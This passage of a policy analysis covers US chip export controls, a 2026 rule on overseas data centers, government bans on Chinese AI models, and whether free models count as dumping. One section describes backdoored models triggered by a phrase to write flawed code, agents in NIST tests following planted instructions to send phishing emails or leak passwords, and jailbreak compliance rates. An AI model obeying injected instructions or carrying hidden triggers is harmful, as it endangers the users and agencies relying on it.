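OpenAI's position was more mixed. In March 2025, Lehane left room for tighter controls on China but also asked for wider sales to friendly countries, which would help OpenAI because it wanted to build data centers abroad. That August, Sam Altman told reporters his instinct was that chip controls don't work, because China could build its own factories or find workarounds. OpenAI also did not get the revised system of country tiers that Lehane had proposed. The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the original tiers and formally repealed them in November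 2026.

### The chip bills in Congress

Congress has tried to limit the administration's freedom to make such deals. Chow reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (2026) that legislators moved in July to add three export-control measures to the annual defense bill.

The proposed Chip Security Act is meant to stop smuggling by verifying where advanced chips are. Depending on the version of the rules, this could mean inspecting data centers, asking companies to attest to a chip's location or having the chip respond to a signal. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that "of course we can do this". Newsroom America's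 *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) notes that the representatives never put this in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

The AI Overwatch Act would bar Nvidia and its competitors from selling Blackwell-class chips, which are one generation ahead of the H200, to China for at least 18 months. *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026) reports that the two companies lobbied the White House in September to remove or soften the chip provisions. Senator Elizabeth Warren pressed Trump to confirm that Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang would not take part in the negotiations. She and other Senate Democrats held a news conference about Trump's meeting with Xi Jinping that month (Roll Call, *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet*, 2026).

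Nvidia's position weakened in November. Huang resigned after admitting a relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that US officials suspect of passing on Nvidia chips, though he was back in the job by early December. On November 19, Brian Mast, the Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a power under export law to publish information about Nvidia's and AMD's license applications for China. The committee announced the release in *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026).

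On December 3, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott gave the last approval needed to attach three export-control bills, including AI Overwatch, to the defense bill. Faisal reported this in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026), citing Bloomberg. Both chambers still had to vote on the package.

| Bill | What it would do | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GAIN AI Act | Give American buyers first call on advanced chips | Negotiators dropped it from the defense bill in December 2025 |
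| Chip Security Act | Require checks on where exported chips are | A candidate for the 2026 defense bill in November, not law |
| Remote Access Security Act | Let the government require licenses for remote use of controlled chips | The House passed it in January 2026, not law |
| AI Overwatch Act | Bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months | Cleared to join the defense bill on December 3, not law |

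Companies have mostly lobbied for what suits their position in the market. Nvidia and AMD want more customers. Microsoft and Amazon want more of Nvidia's chips for themselves. Anthropic also needs chips, and it competes with the labs that would lose access to them under the controls. Anthropic cites Chinese progress as evidence that the controls are too loose, while Nvidia's Huang cites it as evidence that they don't work.

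### The November 2026 rule on overseas data centers

A Chinese company that could not buy an advanced Nvidia chip could still rent one in another country. The Commerce Department decided in 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export and confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. In May 2026 the department reminded exporters that Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries also need licenses to obtain the chips (Quartz, 2026), though a subsidiary could still rent chips that someone else owned.

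Kimi K3 drew attention to this gap. By August, officials were mapping how Chinese AI companies legally rented Nvidia chips abroad, according to *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026). On November 16, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security released a new rule that took effect three days later. The bureau announced in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations had never seen that before, according to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026).

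The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) covers companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. It restricts the supply of chips to data centers but does not forbid these companies to rent chips. Anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips to a data center needs a license if they know it will provide a large amount of computing power to such companies. If the data center takes on such customers later, its owner or operator needs a license then. Officials decide license applications case by case.

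"Large" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's total processing performance is roughly its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. The limit is about 760 H200s, which score about 15,800 each, or about 330 of the newer B200s, which score about 36,000 each.

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, which score about the same per chip as H200s. Their combined score is 32 million, nearly three times the limit. On 760 H800s, roughly the number the limit allows, the final run would have taken about five months instead of two. A Chinese lab could still train a model of V3's size abroad without anyone needing a license under this part of the rule, but it could not train one like K3 at a useful speed.

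The limit applies to a single data center or to several that share work over a network as if they were one. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) advises operators to consider whether officials might count their sites together.

Exporters also need a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the final customer is, because the government sees a high risk that the chips will end up in China. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the required reports are filed. Intentionally or not, this protects American cloud companies, because they can expand in Malaysia more easily than Malaysian companies can.

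Data centers that were already providing more than the limit to Chinese customers have until February 17, 2027 to get a license or face restrictions on future chip supplies. Morrison Foerster says some of the government's claims about the legality of these older arrangements could be challenged. The Remote Access Security Act would give the government a stronger legal basis for controlling remote use of chips.

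The rule still leaves several ways for a Chinese lab to get computing power:

- It could rent less than the limit from each of several unlinked data centers. That would not help much with one large training run, but would do for experiments and for serving users.
- The rule exempts systems that recommend products or posts, so a company with both a shopping site and an AI lab might be able to disguise some of its use.
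- Chinese companies may build data centers in the United States and use them from abroad, according to Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), who write in *No Red Flags* for the research firm SemiAnalysis.
- The government may simply grant licenses. The text doesn't tell officials to start from a refusal.

Before the deadline, Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturers to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and banks put loans for related projects on hold. SemiAnalysis counted $12.58 billion in delayed or canceled cloud business, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). China's Commerce Ministry warned of countermeasures, as EconoTimes reported in *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026).

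American labs may benefit both because their rivals get less computing power and because the chips those rivals were renting come back on the market. The Business Times reported that Asian data centers were looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones. Renting one of Nvidia's B300 chips for an hour cost $7.72 at the end of October and $7.19 after the rule came out, a drop of 7%. Rental prices move for many reasons, so the rule may not have caused the drop.

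### Evidence that the controls slow Chinese labs

The most specific evidence comes from Moonshot, which reportedly expects the time between its releases to at least double, from six months, without overseas computing power. This forecast is for the worst case, since Moonshot could keep some capacity by staying under the limit or using a data center that gets a license. Moonshot also has a reason to exaggerate if it hopes Washington will soften the rule, though a company that needs investors and customers would not normally advertise a long delay.

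Zhipu's late GLM-5.5 is weaker evidence, since its delay began before the rule.

Chinese labs built R1 and K3 while the controls were in force, so the two models are the usual evidence against the controls. But both labs still had access to American chips. Nvidia made the H800s behind R1's base model to comply with the 2022 limits, and the United States did not restrict them until October 2023. Moonshot could legally rent as much computing power abroad as it could afford until November 2026. The two models show that the rules had large gaps and that Chinese engineers used the available chips very well, but they provide little evidence of what a lab could do if the gaps were closed.

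Supporters could explain away any Chinese success this way, by finding the gap in the controls that allowed it. The November rule allows a fairer test. If officials grant few licenses and smuggling falls, but Chinese models released in late 2027 are still only three or four months behind, the case for chip controls will be much weaker.

Efficiency gains also help a lab with few chips. If Zhipu's GLM-5.4 performs like models three or four times its size, Zhipu has made up for a good deal of missing hardware. American labs can use better techniques too, especially if Chinese labs publish them, and will apply them to more chips. Efficiency therefore helps a Chinese lab match today's best models sooner, but it closes the gap with American labs only if the Chinese lab improves faster than they do or keeps its methods secret.

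Smuggling has also made the controls less effective than their supporters hoped. Nanos and colleagues at SemiAnalysis estimate that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips reached China. At 1.5 to 2 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and other equipment, that would be roughly 750,000 to a million chips.

Some of their public evidence is less striking than it looks. The value of servers China reports importing from Taiwan is 75 times what Taiwan reports exporting to China. Much of this gap arises because Taiwan records the country it ships to, while China records the country where the goods were made. A server shipped legally through Malaysia would therefore widen the gap, and the trade category also includes ordinary servers that need no license.

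Prices are better evidence, because the servers in the Indonesian and Malaysian trade cost an average of $350,000 to $450,000 each, far too much for ordinary machines. Nanos and colleagues find at least $11 billion of this trade in 2026. If most of this is smuggled AI hardware, smugglers have moved far more than the $1 billion worth that Amodei thought they could hide, but still well under the $100 billion he thought they could not. SemiAnalysis sells its data to investors and so gains from attention, but it has no obvious stake in tighter controls.

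### How far behind Chinese models are

Estimates from the second half of 2026 put the best Chinese models three to nine months behind the best American ones. Raschka's estimate of 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro and Mozilla's average of about four months are among the shorter ones. Both compare the benchmark scores of open and closed models rather than Chinese and American ones, but this makes little difference for the best models because the leading open-weight models are Chinese.

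Tarun Chhabra of Anthropic gave the longest estimate of the lead, six to nine months, in July. Seth quotes him calling it "kind of an average if you look at models", but Chhabra didn't explain the calculation. Anthropic has an interest in the answer, though it is not obvious which answer would suit it, because a long lead suggests that the controls work and a short one makes tightening them seem urgent.

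The estimates may disagree less than they appear to, because a lab is closest to the leaders on the day it releases a model. Suppose that Moonshot matches the American models of three months earlier with each major release, and that releases come every six months. The gap grows from three months to nine before the next release, for an average of six. If releases come every twelve months, the gap grows from three to fifteen, for an average of nine. (This ignores other Chinese labs, whose releases would fill in some of the time.)

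A longer interval could therefore give American labs three more months of lead on average, even if Moonshot's models were as good as ever at release. With fewer chips, the models would probably also be worse.

These figures depend on which models and tests people compare. A lab can train its model to do well on public benchmarks without making it equally useful at work. The comparisons also leave out unreleased models, so the actual gap between the two countries' labs could be wider or narrower.

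None of the estimates shows how large the gap would be without export controls. A lead of a few months could mean that the controls barely matter, or that they are all that stops Chinese labs from catching up. Comparing Chinese labs with each other might help settle this. If labs that relied on rented American chips fall behind labs with large stocks of their own in 2027, access to chips is probably the reason.

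### Whether controls speed up China's own chip industry

Huang's main argument against the controls is that they will help Nvidia's Chinese competitors in the longer term. If Chinese labs cannot buy from Nvidia, they will buy from Huawei and other Chinese companies, which will use the money to improve their chips. China would then have its own supply, Washington would have lost its leverage, and Nvidia would have lost the sales.

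The usual reply is that Chinese chipmakers already have plenty of willing customers and are short of production capacity. Introl's *BIS Reverses Course* attributes to analysts an estimate that Chinese factories would make the equivalent of about 390,000 H200s in 2026. At an assumed $30,000 each, that output would be worth about $12 billion, compared with the $82 billion Nvidia took in during the quarter that ended in April.

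If China received 850,000 H200s under the January rule, the shipments would be more than twice its own output and would roughly triple its supply, according to the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. The think tank concluded that this would be enough to train models as good as the best American ones of the time, or better. The 850,000 figure is an estimate of what the rule might allow, not a count of the chips Nvidia has delivered.

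Moonshot's forecast also supports the reply. If the company could easily replace its rented Nvidia chips with Chinese ones, it would not expect to spend twice as long on each model.

But a shortage in 2026 may not last until 2030. When customers cannot buy American chips, Chinese companies have a reason to build factories, though a factory takes years to pay off. The November rule may strengthen that incentive. SemiAnalysis thinks Chinese labs might now train their models at home and serve users from abroad, AIAIAI.FYI reports. The most demanding work would then move to Chinese chips, and engineers would have to write software for those chips, which they had little reason to do before.

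Huang's argument also assumes that Chinese companies would stay with Nvidia if they were free to. Beijing's response to the H20 in 2025 suggests otherwise. It discouraged companies from buying the chip just after Washington had agreed to allow its sale, so it was evidently willing to accept some shortage for the sake of self-reliance. Export controls probably speed up this policy, but China would pursue it without them.

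The growth of Chinese chip output depends largely on chipmaking equipment, most of which comes from the United States, Japan and the Netherlands. In his July statement, Amodei therefore asks for a ban on selling China the equipment as well as the chips. The November rule, a smaller step in that direction, makes it harder for Chinese chip designers to get around the limits of domestic factories by having advanced chips made or packaged abroad.

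## Bans on Chinese models in government

Chip controls don't affect a model that people have already downloaded, but a government can forbid its own staff and suppliers to use it. The first such rules, in early 2025, dealt mainly with DeepSeek's app. Later rules also cover products built on DeepSeek's models, and bills in Congress would extend the restrictions to other Chinese developers. The original reason for the bans, that user data goes to China, applies to the app but not to a model running on an agency's own machines.

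### The app and the weights

Suppose a clerk in a benefits office wants an AI model to summarize a claimant's file. If she pastes the file into DeepSeek's app, the text goes to servers in China, where the security services have wide legal powers to obtain it. If her agency runs DeepSeek's downloaded weights on its own server, the text goes only to that server. If an American cloud company hosts the model, that company receives the text, as it does with any other software it hosts.

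Even the House committees that warn companies against depending on Chinese models found that running a model on American servers greatly lowers the risk of users' data going straight to China, according to Prokerala's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Airbnb runs customized versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on American infrastructure for customer support. Its AI assistant handles roughly 80,000 exchanges a day, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026).

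Other risks come from the weights themselves. A developer could train a model to behave normally until a particular phrase appears in its input, and then to write code with a security flaw. Testers would probably miss this unless they used the phrase. The developer's censorship can also affect a model's output, such as a summary of events in Taiwan written for an analyst. A model may write insecure code by accident, and the flaws will stay in the agency's software after the agency deletes the model. If the model's safeguards are weak, it may also follow instructions that an attacker has hidden in an email it reads.

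Ordinary malware is less of a worry, because a weights file in the usual modern format contains only numbers. An attacker would have to put the malware in the software that comes with the file.

### What government tests measured

In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. In one test, the center planted malicious instructions in material that AI agents had to read. Agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were about 12 times as likely to follow them as agents running on the American models, and in the simulation some sent phishing emails or handed over passwords. When testers used a common jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around refusals, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American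 models. The DeepSeek models also repeated four times as many misleading Chinese government narratives as the American models did.

The hijacking result matters most to an agency, because an AI agent that reads outside email will eventually encounter hostile instructions. The jailbreak result matters less, since a benefits clerk has no reason to jailbreak the software she uses, and criminals can download the model whatever the agency does. None of these results shows sabotage, as DeepSeek may just have put less effort into safeguards. The Commerce Department, which oversees NIST, also promotes American AI abroad. The tested models are now more than a year old.

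In November 2025, the American security company CrowdStrike found that R1 wrote code with serious flaws in 19% of ordinary tests, but in about 27% when the request mentioned that the system was for use in Tibet. CrowdStrike thought this was more likely a side effect of political training than a deliberate trap. An agency that tested R1's coding without mentioning Tibet would have missed the increase, which supports the House Homeland Security Committee's warning that ordinary evaluations may not detect how Chinese models differ.

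NIST has also rated a Zhipu model as the most capable open-weight model for cyber operations released by then. The rating measures the model's strength rather than a defect. The committee adds that anyone can strip the safeguards from such a model with a few thousand dollars of computing. It cites a series of breaches at South Korean banks in September and October 2026, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model. A ban on DeepSeek in government offices would not have stopped that attacker.

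### The rules in force

By the end of January 2025, Texas, the US Navy and NASA had told staff not to use DeepSeek, and New York and Virginia restricted it on state devices in February. South Korea's foreign, trade and defense ministries blocked the service on their computers that month because of worries about data collection, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026). Blocking the service addresses the data risk well because it stops staff from sending text to China without restricting downloaded weights.

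Congress went further in December 2025. Section 1532 of the annual defense act, reproduced in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532*, gave the Secretary of Defense 30 days to require the removal of AI developed by DeepSeek or High Flyer, the hedge fund behind DeepSeek. The ban also covers AI from any company that High Flyer funds, supports or owns at least 20% of. Contractors may not use any of this AI on Pentagon contracts. The Secretary can grant waivers for purposes including research, testing, counterterrorism and "mission critical functions".

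For all other Chinese developers, section 1532 only required the Secretary to "consider" guidance against those he judged a security risk. Some summaries describe a much wider ban. WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025) says it prohibits AI from China in general, with DeepSeek as an example, and the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* describes it similarly. A contractor who relied on either summary might drop Qwen from a defense project when the statute did not require it. WilmerHale also notes that section 6604 of the act contains a similar rule for the intelligence agencies.

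The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) then ordered civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and to remove those they had, along with "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations" (Bot Mutiny, *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI*, 2026). DHS dated the order July 24, 2026, the day Nvidia and other companies published their letter defending open weights, but the public notice did not appear until October 20. Agencies had 60 days from the order to ask for an exception. If that period began in July, it ended before the public knew about the order.

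DHS's reasons fit the DeepSeek app much better than they fit the products it banned. DHS wrote that DeepSeek's servers are in China, that DeepSeek collects personal information when users open an account, that prompts could reveal government business, and that researchers had found serious flaws in the iPhone app. An American product that runs DeepSeek's weights in an American data center has none of these problems. The only reason that applies to such a product is that the models "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities", a possibility DHS had not confirmed.

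DHS issued the order under a 2018 law on the security of federal supply chains. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), officials using this law must consider less intrusive alternatives before they recommend a ban. One alternative would have been to ban the app and DeepSeek's online service but let agencies run tested weights on their own machines. A reasonable objection is that each agency would need staff who could test a model for hidden behavior, and they might still not find it. Agencies can also buy American models, so they lose little from a complete ban. In NIST's 2025 evaluation, one small American model cost 35% less than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance.

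### The bills in Congress

Current rules name only one Chinese lab and its affiliates, so an agency can still run Kimi K3 unless its own policy forbids it. Several bills would change that.

| Rule | Whom it would bind | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 1532, 2026 defense act | Pentagon, and contractors on Pentagon work | DeepSeek and High Flyer | Law since December 2025 |
| DHS order | Civilian agencies | DeepSeek, and products built on it | In force |
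| No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act | Federal agencies | DeepSeek on government devices | Bill from February 2025 |
| No Adversarial AI Act | Federal agencies | AI from all "foreign adversary" countries | Bill, not passed by late October 2026 |
| China FIREWALL Act | Federal agencies | AI from "foreign entities of concern", and software that relies on it | Bill from October 2026 |
| Section 1651, Senate's 2027 defense bill | Pentagon | Models from at least ten Chinese companies, and derivative models | Proposal |

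John Moolenaar, who sponsors the No Adversarial AI Act, welcomed the DHS order and said his bill would build on it by banning all such models from federal systems (House Select Committee on China's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026)). The China FIREWALL Act, which Josh Gottheimer and Nick LaLota introduced on October 1, would also stop agencies from buying software that relies on a restricted model. The bill makes limited exceptions for law enforcement, national security and security research.

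Section 1651 would replace last year's instruction to "consider" issuing guidance with a requirement to issue it. According to Zhou, the section names DeepSeek, Baidu, Zhipu, Moonshot, 01.ai, MiniMax, Alibaba, Tencent, Huawei and Xiaomi. It also covers derivative models, whose weights, parameters or training outputs come substantially from a restricted model. Developers can make one by fine-tuning the restricted model, merging it with another, compressing it or distilling it.

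Cooper and Burke (2026) explain in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* that by mid-October the full House had passed its defense bill, while the Senate text was still the Armed Services Committee's version. The compromise text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), is dated December 8 and is still a bill. Section 1651 will bind the Pentagon only if it is in the version that both chambers pass and the president signs.

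### How a government ban reaches a private software company

A hypothetical software vendor sells a coding assistant built on a fine-tuned version of Kimi K3. The example is realistic because Anysphere, one of the three companies the House committees studied, makes the Cursor coding platform and uses Chinese open-weight models.

The rules in force don't affect this vendor, because Moonshot made its base model. If the vendor had used DeepSeek V4, the DHS order would already shut it out of civilian agencies. Its position at the Pentagon would be less clear, because Section 1532 covers AI "developed by" DeepSeek but doesn't specify whether that includes a DeepSeek model fine-tuned by an American company. A cautious contractor would assume it does.

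The China FIREWALL Act would bar the vendor from selling the assistant to any federal agency unless it changed the model. Under section 1651, the vendor would lose the Pentagon as a customer. It could not avoid this by training an American model on K3's answers, because the definition includes distillation.

The vendor's private customers may have to stop using the assistant too. A defense company that writes software for the Pentagon could not use a banned assistant on that work. PilieroMazza's *FASCSA Enforcement Begins* describes a similar clause that applies supply-chain orders like the DHS one to contractors, who may neither supply a banned product to the government nor use it to perform the contract. Mayer Brown stresses that such orders should not affect a contractor's commercial work, so the defense company could legally keep using the assistant for other customers. It would then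 have to separate the two kinds of work and check where its tools came from. Freshfields, another law firm, advises contractors to investigate the origins and ownership of the AI they use.

Suppose the vendor makes a profit of $2 million a year from federal agencies. Maintaining a separate government version built on an American model would cost $3 million a year, and moving every customer to the American model would cost $5 million. The vendor's cheapest choice is to give up its federal sales. But if defense companies bring in another $10 million and would leave over the ban, the separate version is worth paying for to protect the combined $12 million. If maintaining two versions cost $6 million instead, the vendor would do better to move everyone to the American model, and even customers that have never dealt with the government, such as a restaurant chain, would lose the Chinese model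 because of a Pentagon rule.

Zhou expects this kind of chilling effect. OpenAI and Anthropic would not necessarily gain the business, because the vendor could choose an American open-weight model. Reflection AI released its first open-weight model, Beam, in October 2026. Nvidia, one of the main opponents of a ban on Chinese models, had already invested about $800 million in Reflection, so it could benefit from a ban.

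The clause on derivative models would also be hard to enforce. Investigators can often recognize a fine-tuned model by comparing its weights with the original's, but a distilled model has weights of its own. An agency would mostly have to trust the vendor's account of its training data, and the vendor may not know where all of it came from. Fedasiuk's objection to banning distillation, that nobody can see what a customer does with a model's answers, applies here too. The word "substantially" is also vague. If a tenth of an American model's training examples came from Qwen, reasonable people could disagree about whether it was a derivative.

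Replacing a model can also take months. DoorDash told the House committees that it had deployed 25 Chinese model families that cost at least $5,000 each to run, Prokerala reports. The company estimated that replacing one of them, which was part of a larger system, could take six months.

### Sanctions and a wider ban

All of these rules let companies use Chinese models in work unrelated to the government. In July 2026 officials considered going further. CNBC reported early that month that policymakers were looking for ways to limit American companies' exposure to Chinese models, according to *The AI Race Between Washington And Beijing Continues* (2026). After Kimi K3 came out, the Treasury Secretary threatened sanctions and officials discussed a ban on business use. Start-ups and technology companies sent their letters within days.

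By September the administration had decided against a ban. On September 8, however, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the government's cybersecurity agency gave supporters of sanctions an official accusation. They said in a joint advisory that DeepSeek and five other Chinese companies had extracted "billions of tokens" from American models since at least late 2024, and that the Chinese government was probably aware. By mid-October the Commerce Department had not put any Chinese lab on the Entity List for distillation. David Sacks suggested that the labs' own defenses made immediate government action less necessary.

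On November 20 the House committees published their findings on Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the committees cautioned companies against Chinese models and predicted that removing them later would take years and cost taxpayers billions. The committees had in mind Huawei and ZTE, whose network equipment a House committee warned about in 2012. Small carriers kept buying the equipment because it was cheap, and Congress later funded a $5 billion program to replace it.

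Even so, the committees mainly recommend building an American alternative, finding out which models companies are running, sharing information about threats, and punishing illicit extraction. In the report and press coverage, the committees present the three companies as examples of a risk rather than as lawbreakers. The wider ban had therefore lost support since July, while the bans in government had grown.

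### How much revenue the bans protect

Federal agencies are small customers for the leading labs. In mid-2025 the Pentagon gave OpenAI a contract worth up to $200 million, and it soon offered Anthropic, Google and xAI contracts with the same limit. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said the company's annualized revenue was more than $20 billion by the end of 2025. Even if OpenAI received the full $200 million in one year, that would be about 1% of its revenue. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic offered civilian agencies a year's access for $1, which suggests they didn't depend on that income.

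A ban protects only the sales that a Chinese model would otherwise have won. If agencies would have moved a fifth of their AI work to Chinese models, the ban would save OpenAI about 0.2% of its revenue. The figure is probably lower, since many agencies had already blocked DeepSeek on their own. These estimates leave out state governments and defense contractors. A clause on derivative models that pushed large contractors and their software suppliers away from Chinese models would protect far more revenue than a ban on an app.

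Procurement bans can also hurt American labs. In early 2026 President Trump said that federal contractors would lose the right to "any commercial activity with Anthropic". The law firm Mayer Brown pointed out that supply-chain orders are supposed to cover only federal work. Trump's statement still showed how much a company could lose if a government used its contracts to control what suppliers do elsewhere. Anthropic therefore has some reason to want these powers kept narrow, even when the government uses them against its rivals.

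### Who pushed for the bans

The timing suggests that security officials and lawmakers started the bans. The first agencies and states acted in January 2025, about six weeks before OpenAI proposed restricting some Chinese models in allied data centers. Gottheimer and Darin LaHood, who sponsored the first House bill, both sat on the House Intelligence Committee. According to Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025), Gottheimer called DeepSeek "a five-alarm national security fire", and LaHood wanted to keep government and personal data away from a Chinese company. Congress had also banned Huawei's equipment from the defense supply chain in 2018, through the defense act for fiscal year 2019, without prompting from AI labs.

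The labs had more influence later. The House committees consulted leading AI developers during their investigation, and one of those developers gave the warning about Zhipu's cyber capabilities. The labs also made most of the accusations of copying, which helped turn attention from DeepSeek's app to Chinese models in general. Lawmakers who rely on the labs to tell them which models are dangerous will hear mostly about the labs' competitors, though none of this shows that the labs asked for section 1651 or the China FIREWALL Act.

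## Whether free, subsidized models count as dumping

A ban on government use leaves private companies free to choose a Chinese model. Anti-dumping duties would affect those companies too, and would require proof only that the model was too cheap and hurt American producers, not that it was dangerous. People on social media began alleging dumping within days of Kimi K3's release. No American lab appears to have filed a complaint, and labs have good legal reasons not to.

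### Who calls it dumping

The word "dumping" came up in an argument over a post by Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now heads strategic futures at OpenAI. Ball called open-weight models "inherently decelerationist" because they deter spending on AI infrastructure. This resembles the labs' complaint about free-riding, that a cheap equivalent leaves less money for the next model. *Open Models, Closed Minds* (Stout, 2026) reports that Ball also attributed China's releases partly to "the normal Chinese strategy of aggressive exports".

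The AI Daily Brief podcast episode *The Fight Over Which AI Models You Can Use* (2026) quotes an X user, GrowingDaniel: "What China is doing in AI is called dumping." He argued that China subsidizes an industry so that it can sell at a loss, then charges what it likes once foreign competitors have gone out of business. Explaining Ball's argument, the investor Haseeb Qureshi wrote that releasing a frontier model's weights was "effectively dumping", though he himself opposed government intervention. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, retorted that by that logic releasing Linux was dumping too. Qureshi thought the cases differed because the Chinese labs lose a lot of money and the state encourages them to keep losing it.

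Policy documents use milder words. *Red Lines* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, describes Chinese prices as "designed to undercut American competitors", which is close to an accusation of predatory pricing. OpenAI went no further than "state-subsidized" in March 2025, and neither it nor Anthropic seems to have used the word "dumping" in public. In *Cotton to Lutnick* (2026), a July letter to the Commerce Secretary, Senator Tom Cotton asks for strict chip controls and a ban on Chinese models for all federal contractors. He doesn't mention dumping, subsidies or duties, although the Commerce Department calculates dumping duties.

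### What each legal claim requires

Trade law defines dumping mostly by comparing prices. If a Chinese mill sells steel for $800 a ton at home and $600 a ton in the United States, the dumping margin is $200, and a duty of 33% on the export price cancels it. The Commerce Department calculates the margin, and a separate agency, the International Trade Commission, decides whether the imports have materially injured an American industry or threaten to. The mill's motives and the source of the money that covers its losses don't matter.

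A countervailing duty offsets a subsidy instead of a low price. Commerce has to find that a government gave the producer something of value and that the subsidy was specific, meaning it went to particular companies or industries. The commission again has to find injury.

Predatory pricing is a matter of competition law, and a rival normally has to prove it in court. In *Brooke Group v. Brown & Williamson*, a 1993 case about a price war in cheap cigarettes, the US Supreme Court required proof that the defendant had priced below its costs and had a realistic prospect of recovering the losses through higher prices later. Without that recovery, customers simply benefit from the lower prices. Courts often measure cost by the cost of supplying additional units. One more download costs a lab almost nothing, so even a price of zero may not be below cost by that measure.

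Stout writes that a dumping claim over free models "nearly defeats itself", because a lab that gives its weights away could hardly raise prices later. This is a good argument against a predatory-pricing suit, but antidumping law doesn't require that a seller be able to recover its losses, so a company that exports at a loss forever is still dumping.

### Why a download fits badly

Antidumping and countervailing duties apply to merchandise, and the American tariff schedule doesn't treat telecommunications transmissions as goods. A hard drive containing K3's weights would be merchandise, but users can download the weights instead. Commerce could compare the price of paid access to Moonshot's servers with the price in China, but that access is a service, and the antidumping rules cover only goods.

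A free download is also not obviously a sale. In *NSK v. United States* (1997), a federal appeals court held that ball bearings a Japanese company had given away as samples did not belong in the dumping calculation. They were not sales, because the recipients had given nothing in return. A lab that publishes weights under a permissive license is in much the same position. Moonshot might not be, because its license requires large hosts to negotiate terms, which a court could see as a form of payment.

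Collecting the duty would be awkward too. Commerce usually sets it as a percentage of the import's value, so the duty on a free model would be zero. It could set a fixed amount per unit instead, but then someone would have to collect it from each person who downloaded the file.

An article in Just Security proposes that labs take complaints about stolen technology to the International Trade Commission, which can exclude infringing imports. The same appeals court has also limited that option, ruling in *ClearCorrect v. International Trade Commission* (2015) that the commission's power covers physical articles and not data sent over the internet. The data in that case were digital models for dental aligners, sent from Pakistan to Texas.

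Until recently, members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) had also agreed not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions. They adopted this moratorium, which covered software, in 1998 and kept renewing it, according to the World Economic Forum's *MC14 in Yaoundé* (2026). It expired on March 30, 2026. The American government had wanted to extend it to the end of 2030, but Brazil and Turkey blocked the extension, as the US Trade Representative complained in its *Press Release Regarding the WTO’s 14th Ministerial Conference* (2026).

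The moratorium remained lapsed in October, when a meeting of the WTO's General Council ended without a decision (Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions*). Digital Watch's *WTO Ministerial* reports that a group of countries is going ahead with a separate agreement that prohibits such duties. WTO members disagree about the agreement's standing. At the October meeting, the United States criticized the WTO's head for accepting its deposit, while the EU defended her right to do so, according to Trade β Blog's *General Council chair acknowledges WTO reform schedule is ‘overloaded’* (2026).

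The moratorium's lapse probably makes little difference to a dumping case. Antidumping duties are arguably separate from the ordinary customs duties it covered, and the American antidumping statute still applies only to merchandise. Washington would also look inconsistent if it put duties on downloads after campaigning to keep them duty-free.

A government that wanted to act against cheap models would have easier ways to do so. Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974 lets the US Trade Representative respond to unfair foreign practices by restricting services or imposing duties on unrelated goods. Ball predicted that federal agencies would act less formally, issuing vague warnings about Chinese models until banks and other regulated companies stopped using them. He later said this was a forecast, not advice. Stout objects that such warnings would protect American labs without anyone having to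 prove underpricing or injury.

### Working out a margin

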